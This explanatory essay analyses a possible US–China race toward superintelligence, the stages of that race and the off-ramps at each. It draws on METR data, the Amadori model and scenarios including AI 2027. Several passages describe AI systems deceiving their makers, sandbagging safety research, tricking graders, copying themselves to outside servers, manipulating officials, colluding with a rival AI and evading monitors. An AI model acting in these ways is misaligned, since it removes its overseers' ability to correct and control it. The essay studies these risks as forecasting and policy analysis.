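# How a US–China AI race could unfold, and the off-ramps at each stage

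## The race, its stages and its possible endings

The United States and China are competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI). American companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind make the strongest models, with Chinese companies some months behind, and both governments count on AI for economic and military strength. Politicians and executives often call this a race. For most of them, the finish line is either artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as people, or superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. Since September 2026, however, the White House has used "super intelligence" to mean AI in general.

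Nobody has settled what counts as an AI race. The research organisation RAND and Perry World House, a centre at the University of Pennsylvania, commissioned a collection of papers on the subject, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). The editors let each author define AGI and racing. Several described a contest for an unspecified weapon that AGI would make possible. In a separate article, Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre counted five AI races between the US and China.

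### Why a lead might grow

A lead in AI could reinforce itself, because AI can help to build better AI. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, splits this feedback loop into three links. More capable models supply more research labour. More labour increases total research effort, which also includes computing power for experiments. More effort yields more capable models.

Any of the links can be weak. Extra labour achieves little if every experiment must wait for chips, and as the easy discoveries run out, each further gain takes more effort. Progress keeps accelerating only if each turn of the loop adds effort faster than the remaining problems get harder. Researchers call this runaway acceleration an intelligence explosion. Davidson judged in November 2026 that the first link was much stronger than he had believed, but he changed his view of the second only a little. A shortage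 of compute (the chips and data centres that train and run AI, and the amount of calculation they perform) could still slow progress, and some new methods may emerge only at larger scales of training. He considers an intelligence explosion far from inevitable.

The loop could widen a lead. Suppose two developers advance at the same pace, six months apart, and each doubles its pace when it reaches a certain level of capability. By the time the second developer reaches that level, the first is ahead by what would have been a year's progress at the old pace. They are still six months apart, but the gap in capability has doubled. Theft of the leader's methods would narrow that gap again, and some analysts expect espionage to make any such advantage short-lived.

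Strategists worry most that one state will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all others. Some fear that superintelligence could cancel a rival's nuclear deterrent by finding and destroying its missile submarines and mobile launchers, or by building an impenetrable missile defence. James Fearon, a political scientist who contributed to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubts this because a disarming first strike would have to work the first time, with no realistic rehearsal, against an opponent who can use decoys, move weapons at random and cut command systems off from outside networks. He argues that even a state with an enormous economic and conventional military lead could not safely invade a nuclear-armed peer. His argument is limited to great-power conquest, and he worries more that AGI will let small groups make weapons of mass destruction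 and undermine societies from within.

### Four stages and their off-ramps

An off-ramp is a decision, agreement or mechanism that lets the parties leave or slow the race at a given stage. The table uses four stages to organize scenarios and proposals, but a real race could skip one, and two companies could be in different stages at the same time.

| Stage | What marks it | An example of an off-ramp |
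|---|---|---|
| Assisted-research stage | AI speeds up AI research, but people still steer it | Leading companies agree on pacing: they deliberately slow gains in capability so that safety work can keep up, without halting development |
| Automated-research stage | AI systems do most of the work of building their successors | The two governments cap the compute for this work and send inspectors into each other's data centres |
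| Imminent-advantage stage | One side appears close to a lead that its rival could never reverse | The leader stops short and lets its rival confirm that it has stopped, in return for a promise not to attack |
| Post-advantage stage | One side, several sides or an AI system already holds such a lead | The holder accepts a binding settlement that limits its own power |

Fewer people can take an off-ramp with each row of the table. In the assisted-research stage, companies can slow down without waiting for a treaty, and middle powers (countries with real economic, technical or diplomatic weight that cannot match the United States or China in frontier AI) still have things that both sides need, such as chips and the equipment to make them. Close to a decisive advantage, the choice lies mainly with the two governments, each of which has to trust the other or find a way to verify that it keeps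 its word. Once someone has gained that advantage, only the holder can choose. If the holder is an AI system that people can no longer stop, people have no off-ramp left.

If no country leaves the race, it could end with one country dominant, with two or more holding each other in check, or with AI in charge. It could also end earlier, in a war.

### Three dangers of racing

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, October 2026) gives three reasons for the United States not to provoke such a race. The simplest is that the United States might lose, because at most one party can win and nothing guarantees that it will be the one that started the race.

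The next danger is war. Competition would speed AI into military use and leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis. A weaker state that is losing ground might hand nuclear launch decisions to machines, for which the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. AI is also harder to count than aircraft and missiles, so both sides could enter a confrontation expecting to win. And a government that sees its rival nearing a decisive advantage might consider a preventive attack, using force or sabotage to stop the rival from gaining it. Fearon's argument that deterrence will last is of limited help here because, as Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND collection, points out, leaders act on what they believe about a technology. Fear of a first strike can push the other side to move early even if that strike is technically infeasible.

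The last danger, loss of control, has no parallel in earlier arms races. It means that AI systems pursue aims their makers did not intend and can no longer be stopped. Rendall and colleagues reason roughly as follows. Developers train AI by rewarding behaviour they can observe, but many different aims can produce the same behaviour. An aim that looked harmless in training may therefore lead to quite different behaviour outside it, and testing helps less once models can tell they are being tested, as frontier models often can. Almost any aim is easier to achieve if the system has more resources and is not switched off. A superintelligence with the wrong aims would therefore have reason to deceive its makers and spread copies of itself, even if it bore people no ill will. Once such a system is far more capable than its makers, they have little chance of stopping it.

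Experts disagree about several of these steps, including how likely badly aimed superintelligence is and whether developers would notice it in time. But parts of the argument no longer depend on speculation. Rendall and colleagues cite investigations of incidents in 2026, including a hack involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules to get reward.

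Racing makes this danger worse because AGI is faster to build without regard for safety. A developer who fears coming second has less time for safety research, more reason to keep secrets and less reason to work with the other side. Because one reckless project is enough to cause the harm, the outcome may depend on the least careful participant.

One argument for racing starts from the same fear. In a June 2024 essay, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that a healthy American lead would give Washington extra time, some of which it could use for safety work when the dangerous moment came, and the strength to negotiate an international safety regime. Rendall and colleagues object that the plan depends on China not responding as the United States pulls ahead, and on an American government that would use its lead for safety. In their view, the current government has shown little interest in doing so.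 A monopoly on superintelligence could also help a would-be dictator at home.

Sarah Kreps gives a different reason for speed. She thinks the main danger lies in the long period before AGI, when each side has to guess what the other can do, and she expects a faster and more transparent race to shorten that period. Her argument depends mostly on transparency, which competitive pressure tends to destroy. Miles Brundage, in the same collection, finds that companies already cut corners on safety and security to keep up, which suggests that speed is more a cause of the problem than a solution.

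### How much of the research AI already does

By late 2026 the race had reached the assisted-research stage, and one company was perhaps in the later part of it. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, tracks the length of the tasks that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that this length doubles about every 3.6 months, a rate equal to tenfold growth in a year.

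The tasks behind that figure are mostly software tasks whose answers a computer can check, but research also requires judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Naam disputes the curve itself in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He uses data from inside OpenAI and Google on the work their staff give to AI, and finds that models manage much shorter tasks than extrapolations from METR's chart would suggest, and that the gap widened between June and October 2026.

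The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic, which let METR examine internal data and interview staff. METR concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Benchmark scores alone gave a factor of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the current speed-up to AI, and learned that AI helped mainly by assisting people and less by working autonomously. It saw no clear bottleneck to further gains in the next twelve months, but was not confident of this. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reproduces these findings at length.

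Outsiders cannot check much of this. In the public version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic blacked out most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions by saying that the details could show other developers how to go faster. He may well be right, but the redactions are also an early case of competition limiting what the public can know about the race.

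Google DeepMind described a slower change. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research. The Russian technology site iXBT gives the figures in *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026). AI wrote more than 75% of the company's production code. The share of code changes that staff handed over entirely to an AI agent rose from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September, and people still steered or contributed to the other 88% or so. People also chose the research directions, designed the experiments and worked out what had gone wrong in training. An internal index of 92 tests had risen about 30% faster since April than before, but the difference was not statistically significant.

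Seven weeks later Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He meant AI that helps scientists design, train and debug the next model, though the term often suggests AI that rebuilds itself without people. He also told the Financial Times that human oversight would remain essential, as Mint reported in *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief*. His remark therefore fits the assisted-research stage too. He may have been describing newer models than the one his company assessed in October, but he gave no measurement to compare with the earlier ones.

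How long the stage will last is much less certain. For an October 2026 report, the consultancy Gladstone AI questioned specialists at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They expected full recursive self-improvement to begin within three to twelve months. If they are right, the off-ramps in the first row of the table could close during 2027.

### Whether China is racing

American leaders have few doubts that a race is on. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a Manhattan Project-scale programme to acquire AGI. The Trump administration named its 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*, and the president has since said that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Opponents of regulation regularly cite the risk of falling behind.

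Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the politics of AI, disputes the premise, concluding that the story of China racing to superintelligence and lasting dominance comes almost entirely from people and organisations tied to the United States. Rendall and colleagues largely agree. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they find no sign in China's public statements or actions that it aims to reach superintelligence first. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which know more than the public and gain from policies that favour competition. The US government has also repeatedly loosened its export controls and allowed Nvidia to ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which is inconsistent with an all-out race.

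There is some evidence, though less, that China is racing for superintelligence. NBC News reported in October 2025 that people in China had begun to talk about superintelligence and that some Americans had noticed. Public restraint is also weak proof of private intentions, as Rendall and colleagues partly concede by limiting their claim to what China does openly. The dispute is only over whether Beijing has decided to race for superintelligence. China plainly competes in AI, and its companies could build very powerful systems without such a decision, by pursuing customers and trying to outdo one another.

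The off-ramps open to the United States depend on whether China is racing. If it is not, the United States can slow down without a treaty and without handing victory to anyone. If it is, American restraint alone would achieve little, and an off-ramp would require restraint that both sides can verify. Even if China is not racing now, Rendall and colleagues warn that it may feel compelled to start once it believes that the United States is racing.

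### What a scenario can show

No race of this kind has run to its end, so much of the thinking about it relies on scenarios, models and games. These work out what follows from a set of assumptions, such as that AI doubles the pace of research, that each government can see only part of what the other is doing, and that neither will accept second place. They can show when governments would face particular choices, including some that nobody has prepared for. The papers in the RAND collection are useful for identifying such choices. The papers differ on speed, deterrence and arms control, and the editors present a set of dilemmas rather than a single forecast.

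A scenario cannot show how likely its ending is. Adding detail makes it more convincing but less likely, because every added event also has to happen. If a scenario has ten steps, each with an 80% chance of following from the ones before, it has about an 11% chance of coming true. Models and games have a similar limit, because their results depend on the pay-offs or rules their designers chose.

Readers can still check a scenario's assumptions against events, one at a time. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of a US–China race published in 2025, dated each step. Zvi Mowshowitz finds events several months ahead of that timetable, based on METR's measure of acceleration at Anthropic, but Naam finds them far behind it, based on the length of task that AI completes in daily work at OpenAI.

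## A race without any agreement: the model of Amadori and colleagues

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025), by Alex Amadori, Gabriel Alfour, Andrea Miotti and Eva Behrens, follows the race to its end, assuming nobody takes an off-ramp. The authors come from ControlAI, a London organisation that campaigns against superintelligence, and the AI company Conjecture. They want countries to agree to halt the development of superintelligence, and their model describes what they expect to happen without such an agreement.

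Amadori and colleagues also assume that AI will take over the work that currently holds AI research back, and that a country will be able to turn better AI into overwhelming military strength. Together, these assumptions reduce the race to a single quantity: how good each country's best AI is at AI research.

### Why the lead grows and the state steps in

While people do the research, a country that has fallen behind can train or hire better researchers, but once AI does the research, the country with the best AI also improves its AI fastest. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), a survey of expert opinion by the same four authors, describes this reasoning more fully. People who expect one country to dominate think AI would also ease shortages of compute and energy, for example by designing better chips.

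How much a growing lead matters depends on how one measures it. Suppose the leader's AI scores 110 on some measure of research skill, the follower's scores 100, and both scores double every three months. After a year they stand at 1,760 and 1,600. The gap has grown from 10 points to 160, but the leader is still only 10% ahead, and the follower will reach the leader's current score in less than two weeks. To pull away, the leader must improve faster as its AI becomes more capable, so that its score doubles in less time than the follower's. Otherwise it must use those two weeks to do something the follower cannot undo.

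*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* lists other possibilities besides missile defences, including tightly coordinated drone swarms and cyberattacks that disable a rival's nuclear retaliation. With weapons like these, the leader could shut down every other AI programme by threat or force, making its lead permanent.

A government that believes the lead in AI will be decisive has little reason to leave the work to companies. Amadori and colleagues expect each superpower to invest on a scale that only a state can manage and to protect the research like other national secrets. Companies might still build the systems, but a company that wanted to slow down would probably need the government's consent. Companies could therefore lose the option of slowing down on their own as soon as officials are convinced that the lead will be decisive, even if the technology is still some way off.

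### How the three endings come about

If the country that is behind can tell that it is losing, it will eventually have to either stop the leader's programme or accept permanent defeat. Amadori and colleagues think it would probably attack, which would start a highly destructive war between major powers.

If progress is easy to predict, the laggard can estimate when the leader will be out of reach, even without good spies. If the leader fails to hide its programme, the laggard can watch the gap widen, even if progress is hard to predict. But if progress comes in unexpected jumps and the leader keeps its work secret, the warning may come too late.

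The race then continues to superintelligence. If its makers can control it, their country dominates the world permanently; otherwise, humanity dies out or permanently loses power over its future. Rendall and colleagues likewise expect a victorious state to replace rivalry between states with a hierarchy, and warn that an uncontrolled superintelligence could put itself at the top.

An attack also might not end the race. If it set the leader back by only a few months, the laggard would soon face the same choice again, against an opponent that now expected an attack.

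In this model, the country that sees its position clearly is the one that attacks, which conflicts with Sarah Kreps's hope that a more transparent race will be more stable. Both views could be right at different stages. Better information can remove unfounded fears while the two sides are close, but it would confirm justified fears when one side nears a decisive advantage.

A leader that hides its programme to avoid an attack also cannot show that it has stopped, which rules out the off-ramp that depends on verification. METR's public measurements currently let outsiders follow part of the race.

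### Vassal's Wager

Middle powers can do little in this model. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could delay a superpower by withholding chips or the equipment to make them, but Amadori and colleagues expect the superpowers to build their own supply chains within a few years. They think a middle power with nuclear weapons could threaten to use them, but that this would be a very unreliable deterrent, because nobody can say exactly which research would trigger a strike, and a country cannot apply a nuclear strike gradually.

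The remaining strategy, which Amadori and colleagues call Vassal's Wager, is for a middle power to ally itself with one superpower and hope that superpower wins. Four conditions must hold for the wager to succeed. The probabilities below are invented, and each one assumes that the conditions above it hold.

| Condition | Invented probability | Chance that everything so far holds |
|---|---|---|
| The superpowers avoid a devastating war | 80% | 80% |
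| The patron reaches superintelligence first | 60% | 48% |
| The patron keeps control of it | 70% | 34% |
| The patron then respects its ally's sovereignty | 70% | 24% |

None of the conditions in the table is unlikely on its own, but all of them must hold, so the wager fails about three times in four. If each condition had a 90% chance of holding, the wager would still fail about one time in three.

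But a neutral country faces the same risks of war and loss of control. If it has a 40% chance (again an invented number) of being left alone by whichever power wins, its overall odds are 80% × 70% × 40%, or about 22%. An ally's odds are hardly better, assuming the other superpower would not spare it. These low odds are a stronger argument for stopping the race than for staying neutral, because most of the danger comes from the race, whichever side a country picks.

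An ally may improve its chances by bargaining early. The United Arab Emirates used its capital, energy and geopolitical position to gain access to advanced American models and a place in the US data-centre network. The London think tank Chatham House calls it "a valued partner, not a vassal state". Forethought, a research organisation that expects American companies to build superintelligence, similarly advises liberal middle powers to help the United States and use its need for their help in beating China as leverage.

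These bargains depend on the patron needing something from its ally. In the model, an ally has no recourse against a patron that already has superintelligence. The ally would have to collect its reward beforehand or obtain a promise the patron could not later break, and nobody has yet shown how to make such a promise to a much weaker country.

### If progress stalls first

Amadori and colleagues also consider a world in which AI stops improving before it can decide a war between superpowers or escape human control. They don't forecast this scenario in detail, because no single factor would then determine the outcome.

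They do name several risks. Weaker AI could still produce disruptive weapons, perhaps including some that undermine nuclear deterrence. Automation could cause record unemployment and concentrate power in the hands of a few. Persuasive AI could manipulate people on a huge scale, which would be especially harmful in democracies. If American or Chinese companies automate much of a middle power's economy, that country also loses bargaining power with the companies' home government.

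Middle powers would have more control over their future in this world than in a race to superintelligence. Leicht and Ball (2026) argue in *The Race Worth Winning* that these countries can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. That is a good strategy if the benefits of AI depend on how well a country uses it, but it offers little protection if one country gains a decisive strategic advantage.

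The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, describes this slower world in much more detail in *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025). Its five scenarios differ in how fast AI progresses and in whether one actor or several control advanced AI. The online version, *The future of AI*, gives each scenario two endings.

In the slowest scenario, Plateau, developers run out of good training data, and AI systems learn to trick the software that grades them. By late 2026, talk of an arms race has largely faded because officials no longer expect AI to give either side a decisive military edge. One ending is a mild AI winter, in which investment collapses but useful products remain. In the other, someone removes the safeguards from a powerful model that anyone can download, and a wave of cyberattacks follows.

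The real 2026 went differently, though a stall could still come later.

In the Big AI scenario, AI agents become very useful but still need human supervision. China responds to American progress with heavy investment but stops short of an all-out arms race. A few American companies come to dominate the market, and in one ending they suspend their services in Europe when the EU refuses to weaken its rules. Amadori and colleagues fear this loss of bargaining power, which can happen without superintelligence or a war.

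### Faster scenarios with more ways out

The three remaining scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations are Diplomacy, Arms race and an intelligence explosion. Arms race is the closest to the model of Amadori and colleagues. In it, the US president brings the three leading American companies into a secret programme, and China merges its own companies into a state-backed consortium. In 2027 China steals several American AI models and catches up, then falls behind again because it has weaker infrastructure and less practical know-how.

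By 2028, the Chinese leadership sees projections that the United States could have superhuman AI within months. It offers a pause on military AI, linked to its conduct towards Taiwan. Washington refuses because it has no reliable way to verify the deal. In one ending, China invades Taiwan a month later and strikes American data centres when the war turns against it.

In one ending, the laggard attacks roughly when Amadori and colleagues would expect, but it offers an off-ramp first, and its first target is Taiwan rather than the leader's AI programme. The other ending, a fragile balance between rival blocs maintained by mistrust and restraint, is not on their list of outcomes.

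*Diplomacy* drops their main assumption, that countries fail to cooperate. In late 2027, an AI agent called Nova copies itself to rented servers and collects about $140,000, mostly through phishing and theft, before its developer shuts the copies down. The damage is small, but the public is alarmed, and governments start to fund safety research together. In 2029, Washington and Beijing agree to stop their companies from releasing more capable models, while both continue to develop them internally. In one ending, this leads to an international licensing treaty. In the other, safety research lags, and in 2031 both governments begin using the restricted models for science, and their generals treat this as a race for advantage.

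Even in the cooperative scenario, then, the most dangerous work continues for years. The scenario also depends on an accident that is frightening enough to change policy but small enough to survive, and no government can rely on one happening.

### The assumptions most likely to fail

In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Jake Sullivan, a former US national security adviser, and Tal Feldman describe three disputes over whether AI is heading for superintelligence, whether rivals can quickly copy a breakthrough, and whether China is determined to win at the frontier. Answering yes or no to each question gives eight possible worlds. The main branch of the Amadori model covers only one of them, in which superintelligence is coming, rivals cannot quickly copy a breakthrough, and both powers race.

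The claim that skill at AI research decides everything leaves out much of what makes a country strong. AI might design a missile interceptor quickly, but the leader would still have to build, test and deploy thousands of them, ideally before its rival noticed. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) argues, much as Fearon does, that many demanding technical conditions would have to hold before the leader could disregard nuclear retaliation. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) points out that if AI spread gradually through economies, as industrial technology did, the leading developer would not necessarily gain a decisive military advantage. Automated factories would shorten these delays, but even a short delay might give the laggard enough time to respond.

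There is better evidence on whether leads leak to rivals, at least from theory. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, built a mathematical model for RAND of two competing economies. In its simplest form, *x* is the gap in the quality of their AI and *z* the gap in how widely they use it. Once any initial head start has faded, the gaps change as follows:

- change in *x* = *a*·*x* + *b*·*z*
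- change in *z* = *c*·*x* + *d*·*z*

The number *a* is negative if the leader's technology leaks to the follower, and *d* is negative if the follower catches up in using AI. The number *b* measures how strongly wider use improves the technology, and *c* measures how strongly better technology widens use. When *a* and *d* are both negative, the gaps still grow if *b* × *c* is larger than *a* × *d*. In one of Sytsma's examples, *a* and *d* are −0.2 while *b* and *c* are 0.9. Then *b* × *c* is 0.81 and *a* × *d* is 0.04, so the leader pulls away even though its technology leaks quickly. In another example, *b* × *c* is 0.005 and *a* × *d* is 0.0625, so the follower catches up.

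An intelligence explosion makes *a* positive, because a lead in technology then helps the leader extend it. Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with different parameter values, using a fuller version of the model that also includes hardware and capital. The two sides tended back towards parity in 20% to 24% of the runs, depending on the set-up. He drew *a* evenly from a range in which five-eighths of the values already imply an intelligence explosion, so these percentages are not a forecast.

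The extreme cases are more informative. There was an intelligence explosion in 96% of the cases where the leader became 100 times richer than the follower within 20 years. This supports Amadori and colleagues' focus on automated research. But even with an intelligence explosion, reaching that gap took about ten years on average, which would give a rival plenty of time to notice and react.

Waiting reduced the chance of success, however. Sytsma tested a strong effort to slow the leader's research and restrict its hardware, starting once the leader was five times richer. This prevented the 100-fold gap in 93% of cases without an intelligence explosion, but in only 12% of cases with one. His model covers only economic strength and leaves out war, alliances and loss of control.

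The last doubtful assumption is that each state acts as a single rational player. The attack in the model requires a government to recognise that it is losing, agree on what to do and act in time. In the Diplomacy scenario, defence officials do not know what their own country's companies have built, and the president's advisers disagree about whether AI or China is the greater threat. A real government in that position might miss its last chance to attack, or attack a rival that was never close to winning.

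Divisions inside a country also create off-ramps that the model leaves out. A company can refuse to go faster, employees can expose a secret programme, and voters can turn against a race that their leaders still want to win.

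## A race with one turning point: the AI 2027 scenario

Insiders and voters do intervene in *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean published in April 2025. It follows two fictional companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China, month by month towards superintelligence. In October 2027 someone leaks a memo warning that OpenBrain's best AI is working against its makers. The public is furious, and a committee has to choose between slowing down and carrying on. The scenario has a separate ending for each choice.

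Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI, and Lifland has an unusually good forecasting record. The team drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says specific claims were worth making even if each one was unlikely to come true.

### From Agent-1 to Agent-4

In early 2026, OpenBrain's AI system Agent-1 helps the company improve its algorithms 50% faster than its staff could alone. AI 2027 calls this a progress multiplier of 1.5. The multiplier does not include gains from adding more chips. Those gains account for about half of all progress, and AI does not yet speed them up, so a multiplier of 10 makes overall AI progress only about five times as fast.

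China commits to the race in mid-2026, when DeepCent is six months behind OpenBrain and the whole country has 12% of the world's AI compute. China's leader, who had distrusted software companies, starts to merge the country's AI research under DeepCent and builds a guarded data centre at a nuclear power station. His spies think they can steal OpenBrain's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI, but perhaps only once, so they wait for a better model. In February 2027 they steal Agent-2, which triples the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress. The White House orders cyberattacks on DeepCent that do little damage, and both countries move forces around Taiwan.

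Agent-3 follows in March and writes code better than any person. By June the multiplier is 10 and most of OpenBrain's researchers can no longer contribute anything useful, so the race is well into the automated-research stage. In September, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 push the multiplier to about 50.

Agent-3 and Agent-4 reason by passing long lists of numbers back to themselves instead of writing in English. These lists can carry over 1,000 times as much information as written words, but people cannot read them, so OpenBrain has to rely on weaker AI to monitor stronger AI. Its tests show that Agent-4 gets better at some safety research when random noise disturbs its workings, as if it had been deliberately doing the work badly. Detectors for thoughts of deception and takeover also keep going off, though they sometimes give false alarms. In the scenario, Agent-4 plans to build a successor loyal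 to itself, but OpenBrain does not know this.

### The chances that the characters pass up

The committee's vote is the only decision for which the authors wrote two outcomes, but the characters could have turned aside much earlier.

| When | What they could have done | Why they did not |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | China stays out of the race to AGI | Hawks in the Communist Party convince the leader that he can no longer ignore it |
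| January 2027 | OpenBrain stops using Agent-2 after finding that it might be able to escape and copy itself | OpenBrain withholds it from the public but wants it for research |
| February 2027 | The president takes control of OpenBrain | Technology executives who advise him say that this would ruin a valuable company |
| April 2027 | OpenBrain holds Agent-3 back until it can tell whether the model has become more honest or better at lying | Managers expect the doubters to prove their case |
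| May 2027 | Britain's AI safety institute examines the new models | OpenBrain promised access before "deployment", which it takes to mean public release |
| July 2027 | The government slows OpenBrain down, as its American rivals ask | OpenBrain already has the president's support |
| July 2027 | OpenBrain keeps a smaller Agent-3 private after testers find that it could help amateurs make biological weapons | The model resists misuse as long as it stays on OpenBrain's servers |
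| August 2027 | Washington takes up China's approaches about arms control | Officials would rather extend the American lead |
| September 2027 | OpenBrain shelves Agent-4, as its safety team asks | The evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is two months behind |
| October 2027 | Washington joins the pause that European leaders, India, Israel, Russia and China demand | The White House sets up a committee to oversee OpenBrain instead |

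Most of the people in this table who want to stop have no power to order a stop. When the government requires security clearances in May, OpenBrain also sidelines or fires some of them, fearing that staff who sympathise with AI safety will talk to outsiders.

In 2026 OpenBrain is about six months ahead and could pause without losing its lead, but its models do not yet seem dangerous enough to justify doing so. By the time they do, theft has cut the lead to two months. Because the United States is winning the race, China seeks a treaty and American officials refuse one.

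### One vote, two endings

The committee votes 6–4 in both endings, so a single member changing sides would have produced a tie.

| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides after the vote | OpenBrain's leaders and the president, increasingly on the advice of Agent-5 | A committee of 10 to 20 executives and officials, including the president |
| What they pause | Nothing | Agent-4, which they soon shut down, while research continues with weaker models |
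| How they pool compute | They do not | The president closes the five trailing American projects and sells most of their compute to OpenBrain, raising its share of the world's supply from 20% to 50% |
| How they spend the lead | On more capable AI, so that it grows to three months | On rebuilding the AI, so that DeepCent draws level by December 2027 |
| What deal they reach with China | They refuse a pause in November 2027 and accept a treaty designed by AI systems in 2029 | They fail to agree in December 2027 and accept a treaty designed by AI systems in 2028 |

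In the race ending, a few quick fixes make the warning signs disappear. Agent-4 then designs Agent-5 to protect Agent-4's interests. Agent-5 gains influence without having to escape, because it does excellent work, understands office politics and gives officials the best advice they have ever had. *AI 2027* puts the last plausible chance for people to keep control in December 2027. During 2028, Agent-5 persuades the American military that China is building terrifying weapons, and the Chinese AI makes the same argument about the United States in Beijing. Both countries give their AI systems factories and robots. The 2029 treaty replaces the two rival AI systems with a shared successor that serves their aims rather than either country's. In 2030 it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

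In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory through which copies of Agent-4 coordinate, brings in several dozen outside safety researchers, and asks isolated copies the same questions about their work. The contradictions in their answers convince OpenBrain's leaders to shut Agent-4 down. The next model, Safer-1, can speed up algorithmic progress only 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. Its aims are still wrong, but it reasons in English, so researchers can read its plans. They try different training methods, check the model's reasoning to see which aims each one produces, and develop a trustworthy successor in January 2028.

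After that the race resumes. The president adopts a strategy called "We win, they lose", and American cyberattacks slow China's progress by 40%. OpenBrain reaches superintelligence in April 2028, relying on safety tests written mostly by AI. The vote therefore allows a second attempt at building safe AI but does not take either country out of the race. For this to succeed, the copies of Agent-4 must also fail to agree on a story, the new training method must work within months, and China must decide against the war it considers in December 2027. The authors call their technical assumptions optimistic.

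This is hardly a good ending for Beijing. The Chinese AI secretly offers to betray its country in return for a share of the resources in space, and the American AI accepts. In 2030 a drone-assisted coup topples the Communist Party, and a world government under obvious American control follows. China does not survive as an independent power in either ending, which gives Beijing a reason to want an agreement before the turning point.

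### What has come true so far

In the story's timeline, December 2026 is two months before the theft and ten months before the vote. The AI Futures Project, the research nonprofit behind the story, estimated in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) that progress on measurable quantities was at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. It raised that estimate to 70–90% in August. In April 2026, an outside scorecard, the *AI 2027 Tracker*, rated 27 of 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead or on track, 4 as behind, and the rest as just emerging or not yet testable. If events keep to 70–90% of the story's pace, the vote would fall between about January and November 2028.

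AI 2027 was most accurate about coding. Its chapter for early 2026 is called "Coding Automation", and coding agents did spread quickly that winter and spring. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024 to conclude that coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's output, assuming that a line of code is still worth as much as before. Some of his colleagues disagree. METR later estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. That speedup at least matches the scenario, in which AI doubles only the speed of algorithmic progress by the end of 2026.

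The scenario's predictions about politics were its least accurate. The AI Futures Project concedes that China does not seem to have merged its AI companies or prioritised compute, though it still considered a six-month gap and a 12% share of the world's compute about right. The largest numerical error was the predicted rise in public concern, at least on the survey chosen to measure it. Both errors affect the ending, because American leaders have a weaker excuse for refusing to slow down if China has no centralised programme, but also less reason to slow down if the public is not angry.

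Security at real AI companies is worse than in the scenario, where OpenBrain can already keep out criminal gangs and disloyal employees when China steals its model. The authors do not think that Anthropic or OpenAI had reached that standard by August 2026, mainly because of what the companies' own AI agents could do. Real insiders, however, have not had to leak anything to be heard. According to the think tank IFP, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies openly asked the US government in July 2026 to prepare to pace automated research through international coordination.

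A good score so far is only weak evidence that the later predictions will hold. The authors based the chapters through 2026 mostly on existing trends. The 2027 chapters depend on AI accelerating its own development, which the authors thought from the start could happen up to five times faster or slower than in the story.

### The dispute over speed

When *AI 2027* was published, its authors considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, but their median dates, by which they gave it a 50% chance of arriving, were somewhat later. Many readers nonetheless took the title as a firm prediction. In July 2025 the authors pushed back their median for superhuman coding by a year and a half. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then brought Kokotajlo's median for the "automated coder" forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading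 company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it.

In his simplest calculation, Kokotajlo estimates that AI already doubles the speed of coding at the leading company, that the gain over normal speed doubles every five months, and that an automated coder would mean coding at 20 times normal speed. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19 times normal speed, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that puts the automated coder in May 2028.

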